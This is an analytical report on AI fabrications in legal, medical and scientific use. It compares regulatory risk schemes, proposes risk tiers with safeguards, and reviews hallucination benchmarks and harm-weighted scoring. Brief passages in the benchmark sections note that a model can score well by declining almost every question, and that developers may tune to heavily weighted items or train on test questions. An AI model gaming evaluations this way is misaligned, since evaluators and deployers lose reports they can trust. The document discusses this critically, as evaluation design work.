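Guessing would give 50% on each of the first two tasks. The low score on pairs is odd because the model could see the correct answer next to the false one. When models looked for the replaced term and chose wrongly, 61% of those wrong choices were unrelated to the error. They often picked other technical words that stood out.

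The 2025 version gives an overall accuracy of about 50%, which is better than guessing because the average includes finding and correcting errors, where a random guess would almost never succeed. Some of the original answers used as references may contain mistakes, even though forum users rated them highly. Annotators also agreed only 73% of the time about whether an altered answer met the criteria. All of the models are at least a generation old, so current ones would probably do better.

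The altered answers mostly concerned settled questions, and often general principles such as how cells copy DNA. Errors on such questions should be easy to confirm with a textbook, but someone has to suspect them first, and an AI reviewer as accurate as GPT-4o would be a poor guide to which answers to check. If it were right two-thirds of the time on both true and false explanations, and 10 out of 100 explanations were false, it would catch about 7 of the false ones and wrongly flag about 30 correct ones. A person who knows the science would then have to read all 37.

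## What the cases show together, and how to sort deployments into risk tiers

Fabrication rates from law, medicine and science are hard to compare because researchers tested different models and counted different things. It is more useful to compare who could catch each fabrication, what harm it could do and whether anyone could undo that harm. "No evidence" means that none of the studies or incidents covers that cell.

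### The cases side by side

| Case | Settled? | General or particular? | How often | Who can catch it | Cost | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine misstated by legal research tools | Settled | General | About 1 in 6 to 1 in 3 answers, across all question types | A lawyer who knows the field | No evidence | No evidence |
| Overruled abortion standard | Settled, after a change | General | No evidence | A lawyer who knows the newer ruling | No evidence | No evidence |
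| Local law misstated for Sydney | Settled | General | Major errors in 46% of answers | A local lawyer, rarely the user | No evidence | No evidence |
| Invented precedent | Settled | Particular | 1.2% of citations (GPT-4o), 6.6% (GPT-5.1) | Anyone with a legal database | Other people's time, fines | Usually |
| Misdescribed precedent | Settled | Particular | No evidence | Someone who reads the case | Other people's time, perhaps a wrong ruling | Usually, if caught before the ruling |
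| Invented testimony | Settled | Particular | No evidence | Someone with the trial record | A restarted appeal against a life sentence | Not the lost time |
| Invented detail in an AI scribe's note | Mostly settled | Particular | 11.5% of notes | The patient, the doctor, or a program with the recording | Rated from negligible to serious | Harder once the recording is gone |
| Invented clinic details on a prescription | Settled | Particular | 325 to 770 in 600 readings, depending on the model | Clinic staff | Assumed to be minor | No evidence |
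| Benefit claimed for an unproven treatment | Contested | General | 59% of such questions (GPT-4o-mini) | Someone who reads the research review | No evidence | No evidence |
| Weak medical advice in unsuitable wording | Often contested | General | 10 of 15 answers | Anyone with the guideline | Perhaps a lost choice, not measured | Not after surgery |
| Wrong guess at a new material | Unanswered | Particular | About 98 formulas for each match | Whoever runs the test | A failed test | Yes, apart from the money |
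| False proof | Unanswered | General | No evidence | A proof checker | Computing time | Yes, apart from the computing time |

The evidence on how much harm fabrications cause is much weaker than the evidence on how often they occur. Researchers have counted fabrications, and some have asked doctors to rate the potential harm, but none tracked what happened to a patient or client after a fabrication. The court cases have real consequences, but they include only fabrications that somebody caught. The table also has no row for a particular fact that qualified people dispute, such as whether a driver was careless when the witnesses disagree.

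### How the three claims fare

Fabricating a settled, particular fact can do severe harm because people act on such facts directly, as with the invented testimony and the false aspirin allergy. But it doesn't always do the most harm, since the clinic's address is just as settled and particular, and a false address does less harm than those two fabrications.

The claim also leaves out how many people one false statement can reach. An invented allergy endangers one patient, but a chatbot that misstates the deadline for answering an eviction notice may mislead every tenant who asks. But a housing lawyer who tests the chatbot once can find that error for all of them, while somebody has to check each patient's allergies separately.

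In these cases, how easily a fabrication can be caught depends more on who has a record than on whether experts agree. Some of the hardest fabrications to catch concern settled facts. Once a clinic has deleted the recording of a visit, it may be impossible to show that the doctor never examined a rash, but anyone can look up how strongly a guideline recommends a disputed treatment. These examples count against the rival claim that fabrications on contested questions are worse because they are harder to catch.

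This evidence is biased against the rival claim, though. If a model invents a consensus and nobody notices, the incident goes unreported. The claim could therefore be right about harms missing from the table.

The claim that harm depends on stakes and checking fits every row with evidence. But this is partly true by definition, since two of the three factors in expected harm are how serious an error is and the chance that people miss it. A more interesting version of the claim is that subject matter adds little, but the evidence from three cities counts against it. The stakes were similar in each city, yet the models went wrong much more often for Sydney than for Los Angeles. However, this difference came from the place, not from whether the law was settled or general.

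### What else differs between settled and contested questions

Settled topics also tend to be common in training data, easy to check and widely trusted. Any comparison of settled with contested questions could therefore be measuring the effect of one of these traits instead of how settled the question is.

Suppose a model fabricates in 1% of its answers on well-covered topics and 10% on obscure ones, whether or not the question is settled. If 90% of the settled questions in a test are on well-covered topics but only 40% of the contested ones are, the fabrication rate will be 1.9% for settled questions and 6.4% for contested ones. Contested questions will look more than three times as risky, although the whole difference comes from coverage.

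Ease of checking and trust can also cancel each other out. Suppose checking an answer catches 90% of fabrications on settled questions and 40% on contested ones. If readers check every contested answer but only half of the settled ones, they will catch 45% of fabrications on settled questions and 40% on contested ones. A study that recorded only these final rates would show almost no difference, and would not reveal that reminding readers to check could double detection on settled questions.

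Researchers could separate these effects by choosing settled and contested questions that appear about equally often in a known set of training data. To isolate trust, they could give all readers the same false answer, tell half that experts agree on the subject and half that experts disagree, and count how many in each group check the answer. None of the studies in the table did either.

### Why classify the questions at all?

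If a hospital knows how often its model fabricates, how often staff miss a fabrication and how much harm each miss causes, it can calculate the expected harm, and learning that the questions were settled and specific would not change the result. This is a serious objection to using the two properties at all, and it is correct for a system that somebody has already measured well.

Few systems are in that position before launch. Missed fabrications are hard to count because an auditor has to recheck answers that seemed fine. If she rechecks 3,000 and finds no missed fabrication, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. (With no events in *n* trials, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) At 100,000 answers a year, that would be 100 missed fabrications. The hospital can learn much sooner, from a few days of trial use, what kinds of question people ask.

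How settled and how specific a question is also help determine what kind of check is possible. Staff can check a potassium level against a laboratory record, and a filing deadline against a dated statute. A disputed treatment has neither, but someone may have graded the evidence for it. If the hospital knows only that an error would be serious and that staff often miss such errors, it can't tell which of these sources to put on the screen.

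Knowing how settled and how specific a question is helps much more with choosing safeguards than with predicting which answers will be false. In the test of medical codes, specificity explained less than 1% of the variation in how often models invented codes.

People may also disagree about whether a question is settled. Someone other than the model should name the authority that decides, such as a guideline panel or a country's highest court. If every such question were treated as contested, a chatbot would present cranks and specialists as equals.

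### The EU AI Act

The European Union sorts AI systems mainly by how people will use them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring. It sets strict rules for high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, and much lighter rules or none for the rest.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, postponed them:

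- From December 2, 2027, they will apply to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including some systems that help judges.
- From August 2, 2028, they will apply to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as certain medical devices.

Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards.

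The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how the categories apply to courts. A system that reads the facts of a case and picks out relevant precedents for a judge is high-risk, and so is one that drafts the judge's reasoning. But these fall outside the high-risk category:

- software that transcribes hearings for the court's file
- a chatbot on a court's website that tells visitors about deadlines and remedies
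- a tool that builds a timeline of events from the evidence.

All three supply settled information, much of it very specific. The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect people's fundamental rights, but it keeps transcription software out of the high-risk category because the software's purpose is technical and it doesn't analyze anything. The Act therefore regulates AI that helps with legal judgment more strictly than AI that supplies the facts on which judgment depends. If fabrications in the record are the hardest to catch later, the Act leaves a gap.

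The category for courts also covers only systems meant for judicial authorities or for alternatives to court, such as arbitration. A defense lawyer who asked a chatbot to summarize a trial, as Aarons did in New Mexico, would not be using a high-risk system under this category. The Commission says a system could be high-risk if a court used it to pick out the key arguments from a transcript.

Checking has only a limited effect on the classification. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out facts the draft doesn't address can be exempt, because a person has already done the work. High-risk systems must allow for human oversight, but that requirement applies after classification.

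### The international framework for medical software

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sets out four categories for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. IMDRF, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, is a voluntary group of regulators. Its framework offers a common vocabulary and isn't binding. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's information leads to action:

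| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Information "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if it won't trigger any action soon. Software that analyzes brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV, the highest. Software that stores old blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later is in category I.

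The second example shows a problem with applying the framework to language models. Storage software from 2014 could lose or corrupt a reading, but it wouldn't invent a plausible one. If a model summarizing the same readings made one up, a doctor might change the patient's drugs because of it, and the manufacturer could still say that the software only informs care.

IMDRF recognizes that factors beyond these two affect safety, including the strength of the clinical evidence and whether the user can detect wrong output. The strength of the evidence is the item closest to how settled a question is, but it is not a criterion for choosing a category. Detection is included only indirectly, in that a situation counts as serious rather than critical partly because there is time to notice a bad recommendation. Neither factor distinguishes a general principle from a fact about one patient. IMDRF (2025)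 has since published a follow-up document on risks specific to software.

### The FDA's approach to drug evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and isn't meant for chatbots in general. The company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's role. It then rates the risk by combining "model influence", which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and "decision consequence", which is how bad a wrong decision would be.

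In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose. The model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model uses images to check whether every vial of an injectable drug is properly filled. A wrong decision would again be serious, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the risk medium.

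Model influence comes closer to detection than anything in the other two schemes, but the two aren't the same. Sampling is good at catching errors that repeat but bad at catching isolated ones. Suppose 10 vials in a batch of 10,000 are badly underfilled, the model misses them, and staff measure 20 vials. The chance that their sample includes any of the 10 is about 2%. But if a faulty machine had underfilled every vial, the first measurement would reveal it.

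Fabrications similarly differ in how easy they are to detect. A false general rule is likely to recur in many answers, so a spot check has a good chance of finding it. An invented allergy in one patient's note will go undetected unless someone checks that note. This is a reason to consider specificity when designing checks, even if specific fabrications are no more harmful on average.

The FDA notes that some other methods of rating risk include how easily people can detect the harm, but it doesn't make this a separate factor. It also doesn't consider whether experts agree on the answer to the company's question. The guidance excludes drug discovery, where conjectures are most useful. It excludes office tasks too, such as drafting a submission, provided they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

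The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that turnover among the FDA's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. The agency is also seeking comments on a "competency-based" approach to medical devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

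### A procedure for assigning tiers

The procedure below is based on consequences, which are the regulators' focus, and also on detection and the kind of question. No regulator uses it and nobody has tested it.

An operator starts with the worst plausible result of acting on a fabrication, and whether anyone could undo it:

| Starting tier | Worst plausible result | Minimum safeguard |
|---|---|---|
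| Low | Small losses that are easy to make good | Spot checks on a sample of answers |
| Medium | Serious harm that someone can mostly put right | A check of every answer that people will act on |
| High | Loss of life, health, liberty or a home | The same check, plus a qualified person who makes an independent decision before anything irreversible happens |

The operator then adjusts the tier for how likely fabrications are to be caught. The deployment moves down one tier if tests show that an independent check catches nearly all fabrications before anyone acts on them. It moves up one tier if users can't recognize an error and nobody else will look, or if the evidence will soon disappear. An operator who lowers the tier because of a check has to keep using that check.

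A doctor's signature shouldn't count as a check without a test of how many errors doctors catch. The operator can test a check by planting errors. If the check catches all of 300 planted errors, it probably misses less than 1% of similar errors.

Finally, the two properties of the question determine which safeguard to build:

| Kind of question | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Particular fact | Retrieve the record, show it beside the answer and flag any mismatch; abstain if there is no record | The record may be wrong |
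| Settled rule | Cite a source with its date and the place where it applies, and confirm that it is still in force | The model may misread a valid source |
| Contested question | Present the main positions and the strength of the evidence for each | Fringe views may look respectable |
| Conjecture | Label it as a guess and test it outside the model before relying on it | The test may be slow or expensive |

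Contested questions and conjectures need record checks too, because any quotations and trial results in the answers are particular facts.

### Four deployments

This table compares an assistant that tells nurses about patients' test results and allergies, a chatbot that tells tenants their rights, an assistant that explains prostate screening to men in their fifties, and a tool that suggests new materials to chemists. All the numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. Expected harm is per 1,000 answers.

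| Deployment | False statements per 1,000 answers | Share missed | Average cost of a miss | Expected harm | Expected harm with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward assistant | 5 | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Tenant chatbot | 100 | 90% | $500 | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| Screening assistant | 50 | 60% | $1,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Materials tool | 900 | 5% | $1,000 | $45,000 | $2,250 |

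The ward assistant starts in the high tier because a false allergy or potassium level can kill a patient. As a safeguard, a program compares each value with the hospital's records, which reduces the share of errors missed from 20% to 2%. If tests with planted errors confirm this reduction, the assistant moves down to the medium tier and the program stays in place.

The tenant chatbot also starts in the high tier, since a tenant who misses a deadline could be evicted. Giving it local statutes marked with their dates reduces false statements from 100 to 20 per 1,000 answers, but tenants still fail to notice 90% of those that remain. The chatbot therefore stays in the high tier, and a housing adviser has to confirm any deadline or advice to move out. The court chatbot in the Commission's example also gives deadlines, but it falls outside the high-risk category, even though its users may have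 just as much to lose.

The screening assistant starts in the medium risk tier because a man can discuss its answer with a doctor before any surgery. A clinic that is more worried about missed cancers could reasonably start it in the high tier. Showing both sides and grading the evidence, as a safeguard, reduces false claims of certainty from 50 to 10 per 1,000. Men still fail to notice 60% of these false claims, so the assistant stays in the same tier.

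The materials tool is in the low tier. Most of its statements are wrong, but they are labeled as guesses, so they aren't fabrications, and a computer simulation rejects 95% of the wrong ones. Each wrong guess that passes wastes $1,000 in the laboratory. A second, independent simulation that also rejects 95% would leave about 2 of the original 900 wrong guesses.

Before the safeguards, the tenant chatbot and the materials tool have the same expected harm, $45,000, but they belong in opposite tiers. A laboratory can budget for failed experiments, but the chatbot's average of $500 per missed error could mean that 399 out of 400 missed errors cost nothing and one costs a family $200,000. The procedure therefore starts from the worst plausible result rather than the average.

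The order also depends on the assumptions. If a missed error on the ward costs $100,000 on average instead of $20,000, the ward assistant has the highest expected harm of the four. An operator who can't estimate these numbers within a factor of five shouldn't rely much on the order.

### Conversations that mix questions

A patient may ask a chatbot how insulin works and then ask how much to inject. The IMDRF framework assigns software that covers several medical situations to the highest category that applies. When a system groups similar cases, finds earlier decisions and suggests text for judges, the Commission likewise assesses the modules together, even if some would be exempt on their own.

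Checking every answer is safe but can take a lot of staff time. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages ask about a dose, and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer. Checking all 1,000 takes about 33 hours. If a program flags 90% of the dose questions and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the pharmacist checks 140 answers in under five hours, but five dose questions get through unchecked. Missing a few questions may be acceptable for diet advice, but for insulin it would be better to stop the chatbot from giving doses at all.

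One answer can also contain several kinds of claim. A reply about whether to have surgery might include the patient's scan result, an insurance rule and an opinion that experts disagree about. So it makes sense to give the whole deployment one tier but choose a safeguard for each claim.

### Users without expertise

IMDRF treats a serious situation as critical when laypeople will use the software without professional support. This raises the category by one step, for example from II to III for software that drives care. But the framework lists an insulin calculator for diabetic patients as an example of category II, which is consistent only if those patients have support from a doctor or nurse. Manufacturers might well assume that support when patients don't have it.

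Safeguards designed for experts may do little for laypeople. A lawyer who sees a statute next to the chatbot's answer can tell whether it applies, but a tenant may take the presence of a statute as proof. For laypeople, having a program or an adviser check the answer against the source is better than displaying the source and hoping they read it.

Laypeople are also more likely to ask a question that contains a false premise. A tenant who asks how to use her "automatic 30-day extension" may have no such right. A record check on the answer won't catch the mistake if the chatbot accepts the premise and correctly describes how to write a letter claiming the extension, so the check has to cover the question too.

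### Questions whose status changes

A deployment may need a new safeguard when the status of a question changes, even if nobody changes the software. Until October 2026, the exponential time hypothesis was an open question, and a chatbot could fairly present arguments on both sides. Now the chatbot should cite the refutation. The abortion standard and the heart drugs are earlier examples.

Under the IMDRF framework, manufacturers reconsider the category when changes to the software alter its stated purpose. The FDA draft recommends maintaining models over time because new data may differ from their training data. Neither covers a model that works as before while a court ruling or clinical trial changes the right answer.

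An operator can deal with this by giving each settled rule a review date and following official notices of new rulings and guidelines. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers a day that depend on one rule. If staff review the rule every 90 days, a change will go unnoticed for 45 days on average, long enough for 9,000 outdated answers. A daily alert would cut the average number of outdated answers to about 100. Alerts work best when the change has a date, as a court ruling does. But doctors often abandon a treatment gradually as evidence builds up, so someone has to decide when the question stopped being settled.

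## Evaluations that weight fabrications by their harm

A hospital choosing a model for its wards needs to know how often each candidate invents allergies or test results. A leaderboard usually gives each model a single hallucination rate, which counts an invented drug and an invented clinic address as one error each. RxScribe Bench puts these two errors in separate tiers. A rate can also mislead readers about how far to trust a model's answers, because its meaning depends on what it is a percentage of.

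### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

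If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers with each of those grades, the two main measures are

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it measures what the model does when it can't answer correctly.

Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 50%. Another gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 81, so its rate is 10%. Nearly half of the second model's answers are false, compared with 1 in 9 of the first model's, even though its hallucination rate is five times lower. A similar case appeared in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that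 small knows few of the answers, so it probably achieved that rate by declining almost every question.

Models have improved quickly on this test. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in the 2025 paper, at 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 by September 2026. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the test with a 3,000-question version covering the same 42 topics. It dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

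Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with an index of 67, and it answers 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gives at least roughly three times as many false answers as either Gemini model. It still ranks first because it gives many more correct answers, and the index lets one correct answer offset one false one. That weighting may suit a student with a textbook to hand, but it would be a bad one for a nurse asking about allergies.

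### What a domain score leaves out

At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. For current models, Artificial Analysis publishes a chart that colors each domain's scores from lowest to highest. A law firm can use the chart to compare models on law, but it can't show whether models are more reliable on law than on health.

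Even exact scores for each domain wouldn't show how well models answer settled or contested questions, or general or particular ones. One example in the paper is the question of which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. A model could answer this legal question without understanding any legal rule. Another example is the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment. Philosophers disagree about what the thought experiment shows but agree about who proposed it, so this philosophy question is settled and particular. By contrast, the question of how many arteries cross the rim of the pelvis in adult men is settled and general.

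Artificial Analysis's test leaves out contested questions because every question must have a single correct answer, usually a name, date, number or place. A model could therefore rank first in law and still invent a consensus whenever judges disagree.

### Why benchmarks prefer settled questions

Most benchmarks need a ground truth, and the easiest way to get one is to leave out questions people disagree about. When Alansari and Luqman cut down the 1,500 questions they had collected for HalluScore, they removed the disputed ones and all the questions about law.

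They probably didn't need to drop all of law. The finished test includes a question about Qatar's value-added tax rate in 2025, which they classed as economics. A tax rate is a legal rule too, but naming the country and the year gives the question one answer. Those details wouldn't give a single answer to a question on which a country's own judges disagree.

HalluScore also favors questions that models get wrong. Alansari and Luqman tried 1,153 questions on 17 models and discarded the 826 on which no more than two models hallucinated. They later added 500 questions of the kinds that models had struggled with. This makes the test good at exposing weaknesses, but any estimate of expected harm requires the chance of a fabrication in ordinary use, and HalluScore's hallucination rate doesn't measure that.

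### Asking about things that don't exist

Evaluators don't need a reference answer if they ask about something they made up. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built 62,411 such terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "contempt bonis", which sounds like a legal term, and the "Delta Air train crash". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They count it as a hallucination if a model explains one of these instead of abstaining.

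The wording of the question made a large difference. These are hallucination rates on a sample of invented terms, as a share of all questions:

| | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely claimed that an invented term was real when asked directly, but it often explained one when the question assumed the term was real. The tenant who asks how to use her "automatic 30-day extension" is making that kind of assumption. The models also fabricated less when asked for a date than when asked for a meaning, although a date is more specific. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows a wider range of plausible answers.

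Specialist training didn't reliably reduce hallucination. SaulLM, a model adapted for law, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was based on. One medical model did much better than its general counterpart and another did worse.

Invented terms are useful partly because models seem to respond to them much as they do to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real concepts (0.78) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). A hospital could therefore use invented diseases to estimate how a model will handle rare ones, for which reference answers are hard to collect.

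The test needs real terms mixed in, because otherwise a model that always abstains would get a perfect score. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Some of the invented terms also suggest a plausible meaning. For example, levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a doctor might guess the same meaning for the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as the model does. Whether something exists is usually a settled question, so PhantomBench doesn't test how models handle disagreement.

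### Checking sources and reports of disagreement

Graders can check a model's sources even when they can't check its conclusion. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) count an unhedged claim as a hallucination if a qualified expert judges it incoherent, false or unverified. A claim is unverified if it has no source or its source doesn't establish it. This definition of hallucination is too broad for measuring fabrication, since it includes true statements that lack a citation. But graders can apply the part about inadequate sources to any question, however contested.

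Experts can't read every source, so evaluators often use other models as graders, which also make mistakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested automatic graders on 2,675 answers based on supplied documents. Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol both had a balanced accuracy of 83%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of sound answers passed. Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound answers, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

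These errors can distort a benchmark. If a model hallucinates in 5% of its answers, a grader with Perplexity Decider's error rates would flag about 6%, and one with GPT-6 Sol's would flag about 32%. The graders' accuracy also varied with the type of hallucination, so a difference in measured hallucination rates between two kinds of question could come from the grader. Evaluators should have experts grade a sample of each kind of question and use those grades to correct the automatic results.

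Evaluators could use recorded votes, such as those of the breast cancer panel in St. Gallen, to score whether an answer reports disagreement fairly. If a panel splits 55% to 45% between two treatments, an answer would earn one point for describing both and another for making clear that support is almost even. An answer that recommends the more popular treatment could still earn both points, but one that says nearly all specialists favor it would lose the second. Graders can agree on this score even if they disagree about the treatment, because the panel's vote is a settled fact.

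The test would also need questions on which the panel was nearly unanimous, because otherwise a model could score well by claiming that experts disagree about everything. A bigger limitation is that most disputes have no recorded vote, and a panel's members may not be typical of their profession.

### Answering only above a threshold

Most tests give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten popular benchmarks gave any credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

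If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Since 1 − *t* is positive, this expected score is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.2 points, and at 70% it is −0.2.

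AA-Omniscience's index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which is the penalty for *t* = 0.5, although its prompt doesn't state the penalty. Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty, partly because a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth of 36 at launch. Halving it would lower *t* to 1/3, so a model would gain on average by giving an answer that had a 40% chance of being right. That seems a bad incentive for most professional uses.

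If a correct answer is worth *B* and a wrong one costs *C* on average, answering is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The right threshold is therefore *C*/(*B* + *C*), and the penalty is *C*/*B*. The ward assistant's users missed 20% of errors, and each missed error cost $20,000 on average, so a wrong answer costs $4,000 on average. If a correct one saves $40 of staff time, the threshold is 0.99. Adding the record check, which reduced missed errors to 2%, lowers the cost to $400 and the threshold to 0.91, so the model can answer more questions.

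Kalai and colleagues think that penalties based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. As a compromise, an evaluation could use the deployment tiers, with confidence thresholds of 0.5 for low, 0.9 for medium and 0.99 for high, and penalties of 1, 9 and 99 points for wrong answers. An operator would then only need to know its tier. Evaluators could also test whether models follow the threshold they are given, since more than 90% of the answers given at a threshold of 0.9 should be correct.

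This scoring still gives all errors at the same threshold the same penalty. In a hospital test with a threshold of 0.99, an invented clinic address would lose as many points as an invented allergy. Like AA-Omniscience, the scoring also requires known correct answers, so on contested questions it can apply only to checkable claims, such as quotations and trial results.

### A test with labeled questions

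The design below adds the missing information. Nobody has built it, though parts of it exist in other tests.

Before any model is tested, experts label each question as settled or contested and as general or particular. For a settled question, they also record the authority that settles it and the date. Graders label each claim in a long answer separately, since one answer can mix several kinds of claims. They report fabrications both per answer and per claim.

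Severity and detectability depend on who is using the answer, so the test has to specify the users, such as nurses with access to patients' records. Clinicians then rate the severity of the worst plausible result of acting on a fabricated answer to each question. To measure detectability, evaluators plant fabrications in a sample of answers, give nurses a realistic amount of time to check the answers, and record the share of fabrications they miss.

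For each of the four kinds of question, the evaluators first publish the number of questions and the shares that the model answered correctly, answered with a fabrication and declined to answer. They then calculate a total that weights each kind of fabrication by its severity and by how often people miss it.

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler rule in its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a piece of legal work gets no credit if it contains any material hallucination, even if it is otherwise perfect. Like the caps in *AI Consilium*, this rule stops good writing from making up for a dangerous error, but it treats all material hallucinations alike, however easily a lawyer would notice them.

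### How two models can swap places

Suppose a hospital asks two models 100 questions of each kind. The severity scores are relative, so a score of 100 is ten times as bad as a score of 10. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Kind of question | Model A's fabrications | Model B's fabrications | Severity | Share missed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, general | 2 | 5 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
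| Settled, particular | 6 | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Contested, general | 4 | 9 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Contested, particular | 4 | 5 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Of 400 answers each, model A fabricates in 16 (4%) and model B in 20 (5%), so a leaderboard that ranks models by fabrication rate alone ranks model A above model B.

Multiplying each count by its weight reverses the ranking. Model A's total is 4 + 120 + 20 + 40 = 184, and model B's is 10 + 20 + 45 + 50 = 125. Model B is safer for this hospital because it rarely invents details about patients, the most harmful type of fabrication there.

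If the hospital then installs a program that compares patient details with the record, and staff miss only 2% of fabrications about settled, particular facts, the weight for these fabrications falls from 20 to 2. Model A's total drops to 76 and model B's to 107, so model A is the better choice again, although neither model has changed. For model A to be safer, staff must miss fewer than 8.2% of these fabrications.

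A real hospital would also adjust for how often staff ask each kind of question. If nine in ten questions were about patients' details, model B would have a larger advantage when there is no check.

### Objections to weighting

Choosing weights requires a value judgment about how many false addresses are as bad as one false allergy. Using a plain average is also a value judgment, because it counts the two as equally bad. Artificial Analysis already chooses weights for its overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. If evaluators publish the results for each kind of question, readers can apply their own weights. If one model fabricates less on every kind, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. If not, evaluators can report the weighting at which the ranking changes, and readers then only have to decide which side of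 it their own weights fall on.

Experts will sometimes disagree about the labels, especially whether a question is settled. Mislabeling makes the fabrication rates for different kinds of question look more similar than they are. If a model fabricates on 2% of settled questions and 10% of contested ones, and a fifth of the questions under each label belong under the other, the measured rates will be 3.6% and 8.4%. At least two experts should therefore label each question independently, and evaluators should report results with and without the questions on which they disagree. Norman and colleagues say they learned from difficult experience that experts have to take part from the start, because people outside a field don't know which questions matter in it.

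Developers may also tune their models to the most heavily weighted kinds of question. Some of this would be welcome, since a model that invents fewer allergies is safer. However, a model could avoid inventing allergies by refusing to discuss them, so the test must also report declined questions.

Training on the test questions is a more serious problem. Norman and colleagues want benchmarks to be open so that researchers can repeat them, but openness also makes it easier to train on the questions. Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of its original questions and kept the rest private. When it launched the new version in October 2026, 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If scores later become higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that will suggest that developers have trained on the public ones.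 Jung and Gonen's method avoids the conflict between openness and security for invented terms, because anyone can use it to generate new ones.

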